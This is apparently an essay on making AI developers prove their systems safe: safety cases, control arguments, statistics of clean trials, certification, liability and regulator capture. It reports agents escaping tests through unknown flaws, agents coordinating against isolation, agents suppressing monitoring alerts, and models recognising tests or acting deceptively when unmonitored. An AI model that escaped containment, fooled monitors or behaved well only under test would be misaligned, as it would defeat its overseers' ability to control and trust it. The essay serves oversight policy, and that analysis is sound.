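Under the voluntary policies that Miotti criticises, a developer may continue until auditors find that its model already has dangerous abilities. Wasil and colleagues instead propose affirmative safety, in which the regulator sets a limit and the developer has to show that its work stays below it. They compare this to nuclear power and even infant cribs, whose makers often have to provide evidence of safety.

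The developer is in a better position to provide the evidence because it built the system and holds the records. Delaying a safe model also does less harm than releasing a dangerous one. If a model would bring society $1 trillion a year, delaying it by three months costs $250 billion. By the same valuation of lives, that is as bad as a 1 in 330,000 risk of extinction, so a three-month review is worth the delay if it reduces the risk by more than that.

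US courts would limit how such a rule could work. Mark and Scher think an approval system could survive a legal challenge, but only if Congress clearly authorised it. The First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms as speech but not its weights. Mark and Scher worry more that the normal rulemaking process is too slow for AI, and they want the law to specify what a developer is entitled to and when. Deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would help a refusal hold up in court and protect developers from an official who never answered.

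### Safety cases

A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six British industries use safety cases. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case needs an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer holds. A safety case for a model in a sealed laboratory therefore would not justify connecting the model to the internet.

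Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could demonstrate control. The developer defines the whole system, including its safeguards and the people who run it, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. Finally, it divides the system into parts and shows that they could not cause a disaster, either alone or together. The risk from parts acting together is easy to neglect. At OpenAI, each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another.

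The developer can use four kinds of argument:

| Argument | What the developer claims | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Testers overlook a strategy or fail to bring out an ability |
| Control | It might be able to, but the safeguards would stop it | A safeguard has an unknown flaw |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended | It behaves differently outside the tests |
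| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser is wrong or dishonest |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems become more powerful. Inability is the simplest argument, but developers increasingly cannot make it about hacking. A control argument for OpenAI's July tests would have failed, because the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments on whether developers could use them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. No argument received the top rating on all three criteria.

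Wasil and colleagues add that evidence should come from a model's internal workings and training as well as its behaviour. In one test they propose, a developer would take, for example, 100 models that behave identically and examine their internal workings to identify the deceptive ones, which have learned to disobey when there is no sign of monitoring. Even if there were ten deceptive models and the developer caught them all, this would show only that its method probably missed fewer than about 26% of such models. Models that became deceptive by accident might also be harder to catch than ones that researchers had made deceptive on purpose.

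Wasil and colleagues would also ask for evidence that the organisation itself has good security, a culture in which staff report problems, and the ability to respond to an emergency. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster that earlier faults had been warnings, and that surviving them did not guarantee safety in future unless engineers completely understood them. A developer with a record of escaped agents should therefore have to explain each escape, including the harmless ones.

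OpenAI has started to write documents of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

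### Three million trials

The simplest evidence would be a long series of trials without a failure. If a system fails in a proportion p of trials, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

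| Limit on the risk | Clean trials needed | Expected deaths if the failure is extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8,200 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8 |

A single failure would raise the requirement for a one-in-a-million limit from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million.

A developer could run three million short, automated tests. If it updated its model every week, it would have to run about five tests a second to finish before the next update. If each test took an agent a whole day, the developer would need about 430,000 agents working at once.

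But these figures hold only if each trial represents everything the system will do. A popular model might carry out a billion tasks before its developer retires it. If any of them could lead to catastrophe, the risk per task would have to be below 1 in 10^15 to keep the total risk below 1 in a million. Demonstrating that would take about 3 × 10^15 trials without a failure, which is more than any developer could run.

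The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system behaves in them as it would in real use. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that AI systems can sometimes recognise tests. Suppose a system recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. The tests then reveal only 1 − r of its failures, and the number of trials needed rises to 3/(p(1 − r)). If the system recognises 99% of tests, a one-in-a-million limit requires 300 million clean trials. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The tester doesn't know r, and it may change with each new version of the model.

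Real use can also differ from testing without any deception. Millions of customers will try many more ways to misuse a model than a team of testers can. Some rare inputs that cause disastrous behaviour, which Clymer and colleagues call black swans, may not appear until after release, when the model handles far more requests.

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft. A single aircraft would have to fly without failing for about 340,000 years to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour. Engineers instead test the parts and combine the results. If an aircraft has three independent control systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

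An AI developer could try the same with layers of safeguards. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI's former safety lead says he wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such layers, including sealed test environments, safety training and monitoring. If three layers each failed 1% of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. Given that independence, about 400 trials of each layer without a failure would support the one-in-a-million figure with 95% confidence, while testing the layers together would take about three million.

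The weak point is the assumption that the layers fail independently. If one event with a chance of 1 in 10,000 could disable all three layers, the total risk would be about 100 times the limit. An escape attempt by a capable AI system might be such an event, since the system would look for a way past every layer. OpenAI reported in October that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which shows that a system and its monitor may not fail independently. A developer would need to show that its monitors ran on separate equipment that the monitored system could not reach. It would still have to test all the layers together.

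The evidence available in 2026 is much weaker than any of this. California says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control, so the company can't claim a clean record. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not check OpenAI's findings about its monitors. OpenAI's September guidelines include watching for models that recognise tests and change their behaviour, so the company treats this as a current problem.

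### Who checks the evidence

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the checks that OpenAI is introducing. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. The reviewers, who include the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges an important alert in time. These rules are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for the company, which loses money whenever a model is late.

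Clymer and colleagues propose that a regulator consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case, much as a court hears both the prosecution and the defence. Whoever wrote the risk case would need access to the model and independence from its developer.

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different people to estimate each one, so that no single person can choose the result. If five steps each have a 1 in 10 chance, the total risk is 1 in 100,000. If one assessor halves their estimate, the total falls to 1 in 200,000, but if all five do, it falls to 1 in 3.2 million. The method therefore works well when one assessor is biased but badly when all of them are too optimistic.

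Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough, and would let several private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, compete to certify developers. Competition could improve their methods, but it could also make them lenient, because a developer would prefer the certifier most likely to approve it. Ball includes safeguards against this. The government could also assign certifiers to developers, which would remove the reward for leniency but also reduce competition. The government would need its own experts in any case, because regulators may have to make their own risk estimates to check a company's, according to Koessler and colleagues.

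### What happens to a developer that fails

The first consequence of failing to prove that a system is safe should be a delay, because the failure is not an offence. Penalties should become severe only when a developer evades the process.

| What the developer did | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| Could not yet show control | It waits, and can apply again |
| Showed control only under certain conditions | It may use the system under those conditions, such as without internet access |
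| Reported new evidence that undermined an approved safety case | It suspends the system until it has repaired the case |
| Went ahead without approval | It must stop, pay a fine larger than its profit from doing so, and face closer supervision |
| Hid a failed test or falsified evidence | It loses its licence, and the managers responsible face prosecution |
| Continued without a licence | The state shuts down its computers, takes custody of the weights and can dissolve the company |

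The third row depends on continuous checking. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep investigating after approval and to revoke it if the case no longer holds. OpenAI's guidelines similarly call for a plan to pause all affected training when the company discovers a problem such as a new security flaw.

Delaying a model that would earn $50 million a day by 90 days loses its developer $4.5 billion in revenue, five times the most the original FRONTIER Act would fine a company for defying an order for that long. A developer facing such a loss has a strong reason to hide a bad result. Concealment should therefore be punished by loss of the licence, while a developer that reports its own problem should be delayed only as long as it takes to fix it.

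The ladder also limits when closure is proportionate. A developer that never hides evidence and never goes ahead without permission cannot lose its licence, even if it fails every application. It may still run out of money, but it would be free to sell safer systems or change its business.

### Should passing protect a developer from lawsuits?

Ball proposes that AI developers could choose to be certified, and so meet a higher standard of care, in exchange for a "safe harbour", or legal protection, against lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will be just as basic to the economy. He also considers lawsuits a poor way to set safety standards, because juries award very different sums for similar injuries and only about half the money reaches victims. By one estimate, about 85% reaches them under the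 federal vaccine compensation programme.

Ball says that a company whose model escaped from a test and defrauded people could and probably should face a lawsuit, so the safe harbour would not have covered OpenAI's agents. The safe harbour deals with misuse, whereas a standard of control deals mainly with what a system does against its developer's wishes.

Kierans and colleagues would go further and link certification to a cap on liability, as the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear power. They acknowledge that a cap doesn't limit the harm itself. They note that nuclear operators remain liable when outsiders cause harm by exploiting inadequate security, and think AI developers should likewise stay responsible for misuse of their systems. They agree with Ball more about the reward for certification than about who should be responsible for misuse.

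The main argument against a safe harbour is that a certificate is out of date as soon as the developer learns something new. Suppose a certified company discovers that a $5 million repair would prevent $20 million of harm. The threat of lawsuits from victims would give it a good reason to make the repair, but if victims can't sue, it saves $5 million by doing nothing until the next review. American negligence law generally avoids this problem by treating common practice as evidence of reasonable care rather than proof. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't have one either.

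A developer that met the limit would be permitted to run the risk, but would still be imposing its expected cost on everyone else unless it also paid for it. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction has an expected cost of $820 billion, almost half of Anthropic's market value in November 2026.

A compromise would be to protect certified developers from punitive damages while preserving victims' right to compensation. Punitive damages for near misses are meant to make a developer reduce its catastrophic risk, and a demanding standard already does that directly. Compensation is for actual injuries, which harm victims and their families just as much when the system was certified. The protection should end if the developer withheld evidence, and it should never cover dangers outside the safety case.

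### A ban in disguise

Requiring a standard that no developer can meet amounts to a ban. Miotti argues that adequate safeguards for the most advanced systems do not exist, and Clymer and colleagues think research advances will be needed to make strong arguments that very powerful systems are safe. A one-in-a-million limit would therefore probably stop the most capable systems for now.

Supporters of the standard should admit this. They can reply that the restriction would end as soon as a developer produced the evidence, whereas a ban like the one in Senator Sanders's bill would be permanent. The standard would also leave weaker systems alone, because their developers could still argue that these systems cannot cause a catastrophe. And it would reward research on control, since the first developer to demonstrate control could sell a product that its rivals could not.

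A looser limit would avoid the ban but give up most of the protection. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, meaning roughly thousands of deaths. A developer might manage the 3,000 trials without a failure that this limit requires. But if the catastrophe were extinction, the same limit would allow 8.2 million expected deaths. The most useful compromise may be to let developers use powerful systems only where they can demonstrate control, such as on sealed computers with human approval for each action, and to permit more settings as the evidence improves.

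The value of the temporary ban depends on the danger it prevents. People who think AI is a normal technology will see the delay as a large loss for little benefit. For people who put the risk of extinction at 5%, if a developer can't show that its system is safe, that is a reason to stop it. Both groups also have to consider rivals abroad that carry on. OpenAI asks for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

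### Officials who side with the companies

A regulator that depends on developers for information and expertise may come to see the problem as they do. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Plants could follow formal procedures while serious dangers remained. A safety case could likewise become a formality that leaves serious dangers in place, especially if the developer wrote it, chose the tests and paid the checker.

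Large developers might also welcome a demanding process because smaller rivals couldn't afford it. Public money for testing would reduce that advantage. Lowering the standard for small companies would be a poor solution, because a loss of control is just as dangerous when a small company causes it.

Officials can also be too hostile, or use their power for political ends, as companies feared after the government's order against Anthropic's models in June. A numerical ceiling and published reasons would make both kinds of abuse easier to spot. The published version would have to leave out details that could help hackers, but independent reviewers should still receive them.

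A developer that loses a $4.5 billion quarter will appeal against a refusal, but nobody has the same financial reason to challenge an approval. If only developers can appeal, officials will learn that only refusals bring lawsuits. Lawmakers could correct this by letting an independent public advocate, with access to the safety case, challenge approvals in the same court.
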